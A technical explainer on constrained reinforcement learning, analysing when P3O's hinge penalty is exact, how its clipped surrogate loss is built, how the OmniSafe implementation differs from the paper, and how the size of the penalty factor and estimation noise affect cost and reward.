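Consider minimizing $-x-x^2$ for $x$ between −0.5 and 2, subject to $x\le0$. The loss falls steadily from $x=-0.5$ to $x=0$, so the constrained optimum is $x=0$. The slope there is −1, which gives $\lambda^*=1$. With penalty factor $\kappa$, the penalized loss for $x>0$ is $(\kappa-1)x-x^2$, which equals $2\kappa-6$ at $x=2$. For every $\kappa$ below 3, this is lower than the loss of 0 at the constrained optimum. Even with $\kappa=2$, twice the multiplier, the global minimum of the penalized loss is at $x=2$, where the constraint violation is largest.

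Gradient descent may need an even larger factor. With $\kappa=4$, the global minimum is at $x=0$, but the loss still falls as $x$ rises from 1.5 to 2, so a search that starts at 1.8 moves further from the limit and stops at $x=2$. This stops happening only when $\kappa$ reaches 5. However, a search that starts at a feasible point can settle at $x=0$ with any factor above 1, even when the global minimum is infeasible.

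The multiplier fails here because it measures only the gain from the first small violation. Let $V(d)$ be the best reward return attainable under the limit $d$. An agent that exceeds the limit by $u$ can gain at most $V(d+u)-V(d)$, and it pays $\kappa u$. The hinge penalty is therefore exact whenever

$$\kappa\;>\;\sup_{u>0}\frac{V(d+u)-V(d)}{u},$$

that is, whenever the factor exceeds the largest average gain per unit of violation. The multiplier $\lambda^*$ is the value of this ratio as $u$ approaches zero. In the example above, the ratio is $1+u$, which rises from 1 to 3 over the permitted range.

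The same thing happened to the agent that had to take the same action every time and whose best choice was medium. Loosening the limit slightly would not have increased that agent's reward, so its $\lambda^*$ was zero, but the hinge penalty needed a factor above 1.125. If $V$ is concave, each further unit of cost adds no more reward than the one before. The ratio of extra reward to violation is then largest for small violations, so any factor above $\lambda^*$ is enough.

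### Why random policies remove the problem

In a CMDP, $V$ is concave as long as the agent may use any randomized policy. If the agent tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between two policies, its expected reward and cost are the averages of the two policies' expected rewards and costs. When each policy is optimal for a different cost limit, the agent can therefore meet the limit halfway between them and earn at least the average of the two best rewards.

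The agent doesn't even need to remember the coin toss. The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of discounted time that it spends on each state-action pair,

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The average of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure, and Milosevic and colleagues recover its policy with the formula $\pi(a|s)=\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$. Averaging the action probabilities directly doesn't generally average the costs. In the earlier robot example, the cautious policy enters the corridor with probability 0.1 and, once there, drives over the hazard with probability 0.5, for an expected cost of 0.05. The reckless policy uses 0.9 and 0.9, for a cost of 0.81, so the average cost is 0.43. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.5 and 0.7, for a cost of only 0.35. Averaging the occupancy measures gives 0.5 and 0.86, because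 most visits to the corridor come from the reckless policy, and the cost is then 0.43.

For any multiplier $\lambda\ge0$, the maximum of the Lagrangian is at least the best feasible reward. The duality gap is the difference between the two at the best multiplier, $\lambda^*$. This gap is zero for a finite CMDP because the problem can be written as a linear program, which is convex, over occupancy measures, even though the returns are not convex functions of the policy. The constrained optimum therefore maximizes the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$, as the proof of P3O's theorem assumed.

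The scalar example has a duality gap of 1, because the best constrained loss is 0 but the best lower bound from the Lagrangian is −1, at $\lambda=2.5$. Even a penalty factor of 2.5 leaves the penalized minimum at $x=2$.

*Constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap* (Paternain et al., 2019) states the result for CMDPs. Zhang and colleagues cite it when they discuss Lagrangian methods, but their proof doesn't use it. Together, this result and the strict inequality imply that their theorem holds for a finite CMDP in which the agent may choose any policy.

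### What changes with a neural network

P3O searches only the policies that a single network can represent, and these need not include the mixtures that make $V$ concave.

Suppose an episode contains two decisions. Each risky action costs 0.5, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if it takes the risky action both times. Under an expected-cost limit of 0.2, an agent that can use any policy does best by taking the first risky action with probability 0.2 and the second only if it took the first. Its expected reward is then 0.2. Each additional unit of expected cost allows one more unit of expected reward, so any penalty factor above 1 is exact.

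Now suppose the network gives the risky action the same probability $p$ in every state, perhaps because it can't tell the states apart. The expected cost is still $p$, but the reward is $p^2$. The best feasible policy is $p=0.2$, with a reward of 0.04, and there $\lambda^*=0.4$. Always taking the risky action earns 0.96 more reward but exceeds the cost limit by 0.8, so the penalty is exact only if $\kappa$ exceeds 1.2, three times the multiplier. Even with $\kappa=1.5$, training may not reach the best feasible policy, because the penalized objective increases with $p$ above 0.75, so a run that starts at $p=0.9$ would drift to $p=1$.

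A network that can closely approximate any policy would avoid most of this restriction, since it could also approximate the mixtures. Small updates also help, because their surrogate objectives keep the old policy's state frequencies fixed and are therefore linear in the new policy's action probabilities. This lets Milosevic and colleagues apply their convex result to each update of their penalty method, treated as a problem over action probabilities. Each update then has its own multiplier, which the penalty factor must exceed. However, the optimizer changes network weights, and the problem is generally not convex in them.

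### When no policy is feasible

All of these results assume that some policy meets the limit. Suppose that the slow action in the one-state problem costs 0.3 instead of nothing. The expected cost is then $0.3+0.7p$, which can never reach the limit of 0.2. Every policy pays a penalty, and the objective becomes

$$p-\kappa(0.1+0.7p)=(1-0.7\kappa)\,p-0.1\kappa.$$

This is again a fixed-weight problem. The agent always goes fast if $\kappa$ is below about 1.43 and always goes slow if it is above. Going slow gives the lowest possible cost, 0.3, but this still exceeds the limit, so there is no constrained optimum to reproduce and no finite multiplier. Training can still converge normally, and the only sign of trouble is that the measured cost stays above the limit.

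When several limits conflict, the whole violation can fall on one of them. Suppose that the reward is $p$, the first cost is $p$, the second cost is $1-p$, and both limits are 0.3. For any $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7, the two excesses add up to 0.4, so the penalty is the same for all these policies. With any penalty factor above 1, the optimum is the one with the highest reward, $p=0.7$. It meets the second limit exactly and exceeds the first by 0.4. A designer who regards the first limit as more important would need a separate, larger factor for it.

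An infeasible starting policy is a milder problem. If the one-state agent begins at $p=0.9$ and each update can change $p$ by at most 0.1, the first six updates cannot produce a feasible policy. During those updates, the hinge acts as a fixed weight, which lowers $p$ as long as $\kappa$ exceeds 1. Zhang and colleagues count this as an advantage of P3O because the method uses the same loss from any starting policy and needs no separate recovery phase.

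### Whether training finds the optimum

Even when a penalty is exact, gradient training isn't guaranteed to reach the constrained optimum. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) prove a guarantee of this kind for a related problem. Their agent has no external reward and instead maximizes the entropy of its occupancy measure, subject to a convex constraint on that measure, such as an ordinary limit on expected cost. This means it spreads its time over states and actions as evenly as the constraint allows.

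The proof relies on hidden convexity, which means that the problem is non-convex in the policy's parameters $\theta$ but becomes convex after a change of variables, in this case to the occupancy measure. In the one-state problem, for example, a network might output a number $\theta$ that determines $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The reward is an S-shaped function of $\theta$, neither convex nor concave. But it is linear in $p$, and each $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one $\theta$, so the S-shape creates no local optima that aren't global.

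In general, let $c(\theta)$ be the occupancy measure, and let $\theta^*$ be the optimum. The proof considers a point a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the current policy to the optimum, measured along a straight line between occupancy measures:

$$\theta_\alpha=c^{-1}\big((1-\alpha)\,c(\theta)+\alpha\,c(\theta^*)\big).$$

Because the loss $F$ is convex in the occupancy measure, $F(\theta_\alpha)\le(1-\alpha)F(\theta)+\alpha F(\theta^*)$. If the inverse map doesn't stretch distances too much, $\theta_\alpha$ is also close to $\theta$. Then every policy worse than the optimum has a better one nearby, and a small gradient step can make comparable progress even though the optimum is unknown.

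The assumptions are demanding. States and actions are finite, and the policy assigns probabilities with a smooth softmax function. The map from parameters to occupancy measures must be locally invertible, with an inverse that satisfies the distance condition, and short moves towards the optimal occupancy measure must stay within the map's range. The objective and the constraint must be smooth in the occupancy measure. Since entropy isn't smooth near zero probabilities, Wolf and colleagues also analyse a smoothed version. They also assume strong duality, meaning that some finite multiplier gives a zero duality gap. This is weaker than Slater's condition, and for linear constraints it requires only that a feasible policy exists.

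Wolf and colleagues' method, Policy Gradient Penalty, uses the square of the excess instead of the hinge. At each iteration it runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimates the occupancy measure. It then uses the derivatives of the entropy and of the penalty at that estimate as temporary rewards for an ordinary policy-gradient step. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal entropy, with an expected violation of at most $\varepsilon$, the method needs a penalty factor of order $1/\varepsilon$ and about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ iterations. Each iteration uses about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ episodes, so the total is about $\varepsilon^{-6}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error multiplies this total by about 64. Wolf and colleagues expect the true requirement to be lower.

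The guarantee applies to the last policy that training produces. Earlier guarantees for this problem covered only averages over all iterations. In such an average, a policy far below the constraint limit can offset one far above it, and the average cannot be deployed as a single network.

An appendix covers the hinge penalty itself, but only for exact gradients. If the hinge factor is at least $2\lambda^*+2$, the last iterate is nearly optimal and nearly feasible. For non-smooth problems, this takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ gradient evaluations, compared with $\varepsilon^{-6}$ for the squared penalty. The hinge factor can stay fixed as the required accuracy rises, whereas the squared penalty's factor has to grow.

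The margin above $\lambda^*$ matters because training never reaches the exact optimum. As Wolf and colleagues show, a policy whose penalized objective is within $e$ of the best possible value can exceed the limit by at most

$$\frac{e}{\kappa-\lambda^*}.$$

With $e=0.01$ in the one-state problem, setting $\kappa=1.1\lambda^*$ allows an excess of up to 0.1, so $p$ could be as high as 0.3. Setting $\kappa=2\lambda^*$ reduces the maximum excess to 0.01. The bound grows without limit as $\kappa$ approaches $\lambda^*$ from above, consistent with the tie at $\kappa=\lambda^*$.

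The invertibility assumption excludes most networks used in practice. Wolf and colleagues verify it for a table that has one adjustable number for each state and action, except for one reference action per state, when every state is a possible starting state. In a large network, many different settings of the weights produce the same policy, so the map has no inverse. A small network may be unable to represent the mixtures that the proof needs.

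Wolf and colleagues compared their method with a tuned method that learns a Lagrange multiplier, using ten training runs of each in a small grid world. With their method, the constraint held to within 0.01 at 92% of checkpoints from the last 1,000 epochs, compared with 51% for the learned multiplier. They also tested both methods on a task in which a cart must swing up a pole while staying near the centre of its track, where the states and actions are continuous and the theorem doesn't apply. Over five runs, the corresponding figures for the last 500 epochs were 94% and 53%.

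## How does P3O turn the penalty into a training algorithm?

The exactness theorem concerns a loss that nobody can compute during training, because it averages over the states that the new policy would visit. P3O replaces this loss with one that needs only data from the current policy. This introduces some error, which has to stay small for the theorem to be useful in practice.

### From the constrained problem to the loss

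Zhang and colleagues begin by writing the CMDP in terms of advantages. Given the current policy $\pi_k$, the next policy should solve

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_R^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_i}(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_{C_i}^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d_i .$$

The left side of the constraint equals $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ by the performance difference lemma, so this is still the original problem. Zhang and colleagues state that its solution improves the reward return and meets every limit. The claim about reward requires $\pi_k$ to be feasible. For example, an agent that starts at $p=0.9$ in the one-state problem has to drop to $p=0.2$ to meet the limit, which lowers its reward.

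The actions in these averages come from the new policy. The importance ratio $r(\theta)$ corrects for taking them from $\pi_k$ instead, and multiplying the constraint by $1-\gamma$ gives

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi_k}\big[r(\theta)\,A_{C_i}^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]+(1-\gamma)\big(J_{C_i}(\pi_k)-d_i\big)\le 0 .$$

The first term predicts the change in cost. The second, the offset, is the amount by which the current policy's cost exceeds its limit, and it stays constant during the update. P3O applies a hinge to the whole left side and adds the result to the reward loss with weight $\kappa$. The exactness theorem applies to this version.

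The states still come from the new policy, and predicting how often an untried policy would visit each state requires off-policy evaluation. Zhang and colleagues consider this too cumbersome, so they use the old policy's states instead. Belouadah and colleagues present P3O in this form, without clipping, and state the exactness theorem for it.

Because the old states are a good substitute only for nearby policies, the last step clips the ratio in both terms, as PPO does for reward. The final loss is

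$$\mathcal L^{\text{P3O}}(\theta)=\mathcal L_R^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)+\kappa\sum_i\max\big(0,\;\mathcal L_{C_i}^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)\big),$$

where, with all averages over the old policy's states and actions,

$$\mathcal L_R^{\text{CLIP}}=-\,\mathbb E\big[\min\big(r A_R,\;\text{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_R\big)\big],$$

$$\mathcal L_{C_i}^{\text{CLIP}}=\mathbb E\big[\max\big(r A_{C_i},\;\text{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_{C_i}\big)\big]+(1-\gamma)\big(J_{C_i}(\pi_k)-d_i\big).$$

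P3O applies the hinge to the batch average, not to each sample, so low-cost actions can offset high-cost ones, as the limit on expected cost allows.

### Why reward takes a minimum and cost a maximum

PPO takes a minimum to make its reward estimate pessimistic, and P3O takes a maximum for cost because the pessimistic estimate of cost is the higher one.

Suppose an action has a cost advantage of 2 and the new policy makes it 50% more likely. The unclipped term is $1.5\times2=3$, and the clipped term, with $\epsilon=0.2$, is $1.2\times2=2.4$. Taking the maximum gives 3, so the gradient still pushes the action's probability back down. Taking the minimum would give 2.4, and the loss would not change if the dangerous action became even more likely.

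If the new policy instead makes the action half as likely, the unclipped term is 1 and the clipped term is 1.6. The maximum is 1.6, so the loss stops decreasing once the action has become 20% less likely. For an action with a negative cost advantage, the loss stops decreasing once the action has become 20% more likely.

The clipped average is therefore never below the unclipped one, which makes it a cautious estimate of the surrogate cost. It can still be lower than the true cost, because the states come from the old policy. Milosevic and colleagues use the same maximum in their method, C3PO, whose loss reduces to P3O's for one setting of its parameters.

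### One update in numbers

Suppose the current policy has a cost return of 60 under a limit of 50, with $\gamma=0.99$. The offset is $0.01\times10=0.1$. With $\kappa=20$, the penalty at the start of the update is 2.

If a gradient step lowers the surrogate cost by 0.04, the value inside the hinge falls to 0.06 and the penalty to 1.2. The step lowers the total loss as long as it raises the reward loss by less than 0.8. If further steps bring the surrogate change to −0.1, the predicted cost return is exactly 50 and the penalty falls to zero. The remaining steps then optimize only the reward loss until the predicted cost rises above the limit again.

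As long as the value inside the hinge is positive, its size has no effect on the gradient, which is

$$\nabla\mathcal L_R^{\text{CLIP}}+\kappa\,\nabla\mathcal L_C^{\text{CLIP}}.$$

The effective multiplier, the weight a method actually puts on the cost gradient, is either $\kappa$ or zero for each batch. With $\kappa = 20$, the weight is 20 whether the predicted excess is 0.06 or 0.0001, and it drops to 0 once the excess is gone.

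The penalty can also become active before the policy violates the constraint. With a current cost return of 45, the offset is −0.05, so the hinge term becomes positive when the surrogate predicts a rise of more than 0.05.

Clipping limits how far a single update can go in the other direction. Each sample can lower the clipped cost term by at most $\epsilon$ times the size of its advantage, so the average can fall by at most $\epsilon\,\mathbb E|A_C|$. For an offset of 0.1 and $\epsilon=0.2$, the penalty can reach zero within the update only if the cost advantages average at least 0.5 in size. In the one-state problem at $p=0.9$, their average size is 0.18, so the clipped term can fall by at most 0.036, while the excess is 0.7. The penalty therefore stays positive throughout that update, but it stops pushing $p$ down once $p$ reaches 0.72.

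### The error from using the old policy's states

For each state $s$, take the average advantage of the new policy's actions, and let $A_{\max}$ be the largest absolute value of this average over all states, for the reward and every cost. Replacing one state distribution with another changes an average by at most $A_{\max}$ times the total difference between the distributions,

$$A_{\max}\sum_s\big|d^{\pi}(s)-d^{\pi_k}(s)\big| .$$

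The states differ only because the actions differ. If $D_{TV}(s)$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in $s$, a changed action can affect every later state, which adds up to

$$\sum_s\big|d^{\pi}(s)-d^{\pi_k}(s)\big|\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[D_{TV}(s)\big]\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the average KL divergence between the policies over the old states. The second inequality follows from Pinsker's inequality, $D_{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, and the fact that the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. Zhang and colleagues take this part from Achiam and colleagues, who used it for CPO.

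The hinge doesn't magnify errors, because changing its input by some amount changes its output by at most the same amount. The reward term therefore contributes the error once and each of the $m$ costs contributes it $\kappa$ times, so the two losses differ by at most

$$(1+\kappa m)\,\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}\,A_{\max},$$

or $\mathcal O(\kappa m\sqrt\delta)$ when everything else is fixed.

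With one cost and P3O's published settings of $\kappa=20$, $\gamma=0.99$ and a KL limit of $\delta=0.01$, the formula gives a bound of about $294\,A_{\max}$. Simply knowing the range of the averages gives a tighter one. Both averages lie between $-A_{\max}$ and $A_{\max}$, so they differ by at most $2A_{\max}$, and the losses differ by at most $42\,A_{\max}$. The formula improves on this only when $\delta$ is below about 0.0002, a fiftieth of the permitted value.

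The formula is loose partly because it treats $A_{\max}$ as a constant. The old policy's average advantage is zero in every state, so $A_{\max}$ also shrinks as the policies approach each other. In the corridor example, the surrogate's error was the product of the changes in the two probabilities, so halving both changes would divide the error by four.

This bound is too loose to certify that an update is safe. The documentation for OmniSafe, an open-source library for safe reinforcement learning, gives the same kind of bound for another method, in units of return, on its page *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*. Under that bound, with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the cost return can exceed its limit by about 1,400 times the largest expected advantage.

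The bound still shows what the error depends on. It vanishes as $\delta$ goes to zero, which justifies taking small steps and collecting fresh data after each one. It also grows with $\kappa$, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the penalty factor must stay finite. This matters most near the cost limit, where an error of 0.01 in the cost surrogate can change the loss by 0.2 at $\kappa=20$.

### The two algorithms

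P3O's outer loop follows PPO's but also tracks costs. The agent runs the current policy and stores the trajectories. For each time step, it computes the discounted sum of the rewards that followed and estimates the reward advantage using a value network, a second neural network that predicts future reward. It does the same for every cost, with a separate value network for each. The inner loop then updates the policy, and regression fits the value networks to the new discounted sums.

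In the Circle task, the agent earns reward for running around a circle but must stay inside a narrower zone. Each batch in this task contains 30,000 steps, or 30 full episodes, so ten million steps of training allow about 333 policy updates.

The offset depends on the estimate of $J_C(\pi_k)$ from these episodes, and that estimate can be noisy. In Gather, the agent collects apples and avoids bombs, with a limit of 0.5 bombs per episode, and a batch again contains 30 episodes. If bomb hits followed a Poisson distribution with mean 0.5, the standard error of the average would be about 0.13, a quarter of the limit. A policy exactly at the limit would then appear to be above it in some batches and below it in others.

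The inner loop repeats up to $N$ times:

1. Compute the clipped reward loss and the clipped cost losses.
2. Take a gradient step on the P3O loss.
3. Multiply $\kappa$ by a number $\rho>1$, up to a maximum $\kappa_{\max}$.
4. Stop if the KL divergence from $\pi_k$ has left the interval $[\delta^-,\delta^+]$.

The growing $\kappa$ is one of two ways to handle an unknown Lagrange multiplier. The other is to keep $\kappa$ fixed and normalize the advantages.

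Zhang and colleagues say the lower end of the interval is meant to stop the loop when two successive steps are nearly the same. But the printed test compares the new policy with $\pi_k$, not with the previous step, so a positive $\delta^-$ could end the loop after a small first step. Their settings avoid this problem by using the interval $[0,0.01]$. Because a KL divergence is never negative, only the upper end matters.

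The KL test can keep the policy closer to the old one than clipping alone does. In the one-state problem, with reward as the only aim, a KL limit of 0.01 would stop the run near $p=0.26$, whereas clipping alone let it reach 0.36. But the algorithm runs the test after the gradient step and keeps that step even if it overshoots, so the policy can end up slightly outside the limit.

### Normalizing the advantages

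The required penalty factor $\kappa$ depends on the units of reward and cost. To use one value for every task, Zhang and colleagues rescale the advantages so that they roughly follow a standard normal distribution. They then fix $\kappa$ at 20.

Let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_C$ be the standard deviations of the reward and cost advantages in a batch. Dividing each advantage by its own standard deviation is equivalent, up to an overall scale, to using the original advantages with a penalty factor of

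$$\kappa\,\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_C}.$$

If the designer doubles every reward, both $\lambda^*$ and $\sigma_R$ double, so $\kappa=20$ is as adequate as before. In original units, the factor changes from batch to batch with the spread of the advantages, so it is fixed only on the normalized scale. *Proximal Policy Optimization*, an annotated implementation of PPO from labml.ai, notes that normalization biases the estimated policy gradient but greatly reduces its variance.

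The offset needs the same rescaling. If $\mu_C$ is the batch mean of the cost advantages and $\hat A_C=(A_C-\mu_C)/\sigma_C$ is the normalized advantage, then, because importance ratios average 1,

$$\mathbb E[rA_C]+(1-\gamma)(J_C-d)=\sigma_C\left(\mathbb E[r\hat A_C]+\frac{(1-\gamma)(J_C-d)+\mu_C}{\sigma_C}\right).$$

The fraction on the right is the offset in *normalized P3O*, a variant that *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) uses to train a walking robot. Zhang and colleagues describe normalizing the advantages but do not describe a corresponding change to the offset.

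If the offset is not rescaled, the penalty switches off at the wrong point. In the earlier update, with an offset of 0.1 and $\sigma_C=0.5$, the penalty would switch off once the normalized surrogate had fallen by 0.1. That is a fall of 0.05 in original units, which corresponds to a predicted cost return of 55, still above the limit of 50. With $\sigma_C=2$, the penalty would continue until the predicted cost return was 40. Apart from the small effect of $\mu_C$, this error mainly affects how quickly training approaches the limit, because the offset is zero at $J_C=d$ whatever the scale.

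### Several costs and several agents

Each additional cost needs its own value network and adds one hinge to the sum. Each hinge becomes active or inactive independently of the others. In a navigation task from Zhang and colleagues, the agent has a limit of 25 for contact with hazards and 20 for contact with pillars. Early in training, it breaks the hazard limit but seldom reaches a pillar. As it learns to move faster, the pillar limit also becomes hard to meet, and the same loss handles both stages.

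The humanoid version gives each constraint its own factor $\kappa_j$ instead of a single $\kappa$. The designer can then rank the constraints but has to tune a factor for each one.

Training may not converge well when more penalty terms are added. *CaT* (2024), which trains four-legged robots with a rival method, reproduced normalized P3O for comparison. The reproduction grouped constraints of the same type, used graded costs instead of yes-or-no ones, and moved two foot-contact requirements into the reward, because the method had difficulty converging otherwise. This is a single reproduction by the developers of a competing method, so it doesn't establish a general limit on the number of constraints.

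Zhang and colleagues propose MAP3O for problems with several agents. Each agent sees only its own observations, but all the agents share the reward, the cost and the cost limit. In the test task, three agents spread out to three destinations, with a cost of 1 whenever any two collide and a limit of 0.5. All the networks are recurrent, meaning they carry memory from one step to the next, which helps compensate for the missing observations.

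In the decentralized version, each agent trains its own policy and value networks on the P3O loss. In centralized training, the agents share one policy, and the value networks receive all agents' observations. Each agent still acts on its own observation, so the other agents' observations are needed only during training.

Decentralized updates can overcorrect. If the team's offset is 0.1, each of three agents may change its policy enough to remove the whole excess, because its surrogate holds the other two policies fixed. If the effects add up, the combined reduction could be up to three times what is needed. The printed multi-agent algorithms also omit the growing penalty factor and the KL stopping rule, so only clipping limits how much each agent's policy changes.

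### What the OmniSafe code does differently

The OmniSafe library includes an implementation of P3O that departs from the printed algorithm in several ways.

| | Zhang and colleagues | OmniSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Cost surrogate | Clipped, with the maximum | Not clipped |
| Offset | $(1-\gamma)(J_C-d)$ | Episode cost minus $d$ |
| Cost total | Discounted | Undiscounted |
| Cost advantages | Centred and scaled | Centred only, as an option |
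| Penalty factor | Growing, or fixed at 20 | Fixed |
| KL test | After each gradient step | After each pass through the batch |
| Number of costs | Any | One |

In OmniSafe, the reward term is the PPO loss, with the usual clipping and minimum, plus an entropy bonus that encourages the policy to keep its actions random. The cost term is a plain average of $r(\theta)A_C$. OmniSafe's documentation, *Penalty Function Algorithms*, also gives the cost term without clipping.

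Without clipping, the loss keeps falling as a costly action becomes rarer, however far the ratio has moved. In the one-state problem at $p=0.9$, the printed cost term stops pushing $p$ down at 0.72, but OmniSafe's would push it to the limit. The KL test is the main restraint on such a move, but OmniSafe applies it only after a full pass through the data, which can include many gradient steps.

The missing factor $1-\gamma$ has a larger effect. With a cost of 60 and a limit of 50, OmniSafe's offset is 10 instead of 0.1. A surrogate change of −0.04 leaves 9.96 inside the hinge, so the penalty is 199.2, compared with 1.2 in the printed loss. The surrogate would have to fall by 10 before the penalty switched off, so in practice the penalty stays on for the entire update. The cost gradient doesn't grow with the penalty, because the offset is a constant.

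The reverse happens below the limit. With a cost of 45, the offset is −5, and the hinge term stays at zero even if the surrogate predicts a return well above 50. In the printed loss, the term would become positive after a predicted rise of 0.05. In OmniSafe, the last measured cost therefore determines almost entirely whether the penalty is active for the whole update, and the penalty loses most of the printed loss's ability to respond to a predicted violation. This probably makes the cost swing more widely around the limit.

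A formula without a separate $1-\gamma$ can be correct. Milosevic and colleagues, for example, include the factor in their definitions of cost and advantage, so both terms have the same scale. In OmniSafe, the scales differ because the average advantage is the change per step from single actions, while the offset is a total for an episode.

The undiscounted total has an advantage because benchmarks usually state their limits for whole episodes. With a strictly discounted offset, a robot that reaches such a limit over a full episode could appear to be far below it. To match the surrogate's scale, the episode excess would need to be multiplied by roughly one over the episode length, not by $1-\gamma$. An excess of 10 over 1,000 steps would then give an offset of about 0.01.

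OmniSafe records this total when an episode ends, and the logger averages it over the last 50 episodes. If each batch contains 20 episodes, the average covers two and a half batches, so it includes episodes from older policies. The penalty can therefore continue for an update or two after the cost has fallen below the limit, and start late when the cost rises above it.

The effect of $\kappa$ also depends on how the advantages are scaled. OmniSafe can divide reward advantages by their standard deviation $\sigma_R$, but it only subtracts the mean from cost advantages. The weight on cost in original units is then $\kappa\sigma_R$. In the normalized version that Zhang and colleagues describe, it is $\kappa\sigma_R/\sigma_C$, where $\sigma_C$ is the standard deviation of the cost advantages. If $\sigma_C$ is 0.1, $\kappa=20$ gives the cost one tenth as much weight in OmniSafe as in their version.

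## How large should the penalty factor be, and what does it cost in reward?

A P3O agent gives up reward for safety through both the cost limit $d$ and the penalty factor $\kappa$. The cost limit determines the highest reward any feasible policy can achieve, even with perfect optimization. As long as the penalty is exact, $\kappa$ doesn't change that maximum, but it affects how close training gets to the best feasible policy and whether it ends above or below the cost limit.

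### What the limit costs

In the earlier task with ten decisions, going fast adds 0.1 to the cost each time, and the reward for it falls with each decision. The agent earns a total reward of 0.55 without a limit on the cost. A limit of 0.55 reduces the best reward to 0.425, and a limit of 0.25 reduces it to 0.23. No choice of $\kappa$ can recover the lost reward while keeping the cost within the limit.

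The limit also changes how large $\kappa$ has to be. The multiplier $\lambda^*$ is 0.5 for $d=0.55$ and 0.8 for $d=0.25$, because the tighter limit forces the agent to give up going fast at decisions where it earns more. A penalty factor of 0.65 is therefore exact for $d=0.55$ but too small for $d=0.25$, where the agent goes fast at the first four decisions and exceeds the limit with a cost of 0.4.

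A result from offline learning, where the agent trains on recorded data, fits this pattern. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that chooses among five weights on the cost, from 0 to 5. Moving the three middle weights closer to zero made little difference under a strict cost limit of 5 but improved the policies under looser limits such as 40.

Zhang and colleagues varied the limit $d$ on AntCircle, the Circle task with a four-legged robot. They report that P3O met every limit they tried, with a final cost close to the limit, while the rival methods were too conservative. P3O didn't seem to need a new penalty factor for each limit, at least on that task.

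### When the factor is too small

If $\kappa$ is below $\lambda^*$, the agent can improve its penalized objective by exceeding the cost limit, and more training only makes it better at doing so. Milosevic and colleagues may have seen this in P2BPO, a relative of P3O that has no penalty factor to adjust. Its final cost on CarButton, a navigation task, was 125 under a limit of 25. They suggest the missing factor as a possible reason but did not test it.

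*Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024) argues instead that P3O penalizes too little when the initial violation is large, so the cost falls slowly. The hinge penalty does have the same slope at any distance above the limit, but a larger $\kappa$ would probably not help much. With $\kappa=20$ and normalized advantages, the cost gradient already has 20/21 of the total weight, or about 95%, and $\kappa=100$ would raise this only to 99%. The clipping range and the KL limit restrict how far the policy can move in one update. This criticism also comes from a paper that proposes a competing method and uses three training runs per task.

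### When the factor is too large

A large penalty factor $\kappa$ multiplies the errors in the cost estimate as well as the cost itself. If the reward and cost gradients have independent errors of the same size, then with $\kappa=20$ the error in their weighted sum is about 20 times the error in the reward gradient alone. This makes the reward signal hard to detect while the penalty is active. The bound on P3O's surrogate error grows with $\kappa$ for the same reason.

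A large penalty factor can hurt most early in training. An agent that starts above the cost limit receives almost pure cost gradients until it becomes feasible. In a navigation task, standing still is an easy way to avoid hazards, so the agent may learn to do very little before it learns to reach the goal.

P3O's results on PointGoal, another navigation task, look like this kind of failure. Milosevic and colleagues ran P3O with its recommended settings under a cost limit of 25. It finished with a cost of 17.1 and a reward of only 5.7, while C-TRPO, a trust-region method, earned a reward of 19.3 at a cost of 23.3. P3O's lower cost explains little of the difference in reward. An agent that followed C-TRPO's policy in 73% of episodes and stood still in the rest would also have a cost of about 17, but its reward would be about 14, assuming that standing still adds no reward or cost. P3O had therefore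 failed to learn much of the task. The experiment did not vary the penalty factor $\kappa$, so it can't show that $\kappa$ caused the failure.

### How noise produces caution

Even an agent that has learned the task can end up too cautious, because P3O uses a noisy estimate to determine whether the cost exceeds the limit. The following calculation illustrates this under simple assumptions. The estimated cost is the true cost $J_C$ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The estimate at the start of an update determines whether the penalty is on for the whole update. The gradients are exact, each update is small and proportional to its gradient, and each extra unit of cost adds $\lambda^*$ units of reward on both sides of the limit.

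The weight on the cost gradient is $\kappa$ when the estimate exceeds $d$ and zero otherwise. Its average over many updates is

$$\kappa\,\Pr(\text{estimated cost}>d)=\kappa\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{J_C-d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If this average is below $\lambda^*$, the reward gradient wins and the cost rises. If it is above $\lambda^*$, the cost falls. Training settles where the two are equal, at

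$$J_C=d+\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\lambda^*}{\kappa}\right).$$

For $\lambda^*=2$, this gives:

| Penalty factor $\kappa$ | Updates with the penalty on | Where the cost settles |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 80% | 0.84σ above the limit |
| 4 | 50% | At the limit |
| 6 | 33% | 0.43σ below the limit |
| 20 | 10% | 1.28σ below the limit |
| 30 | 7% | 1.50σ below the limit |
| 200 | 1% | 2.33σ below the limit |

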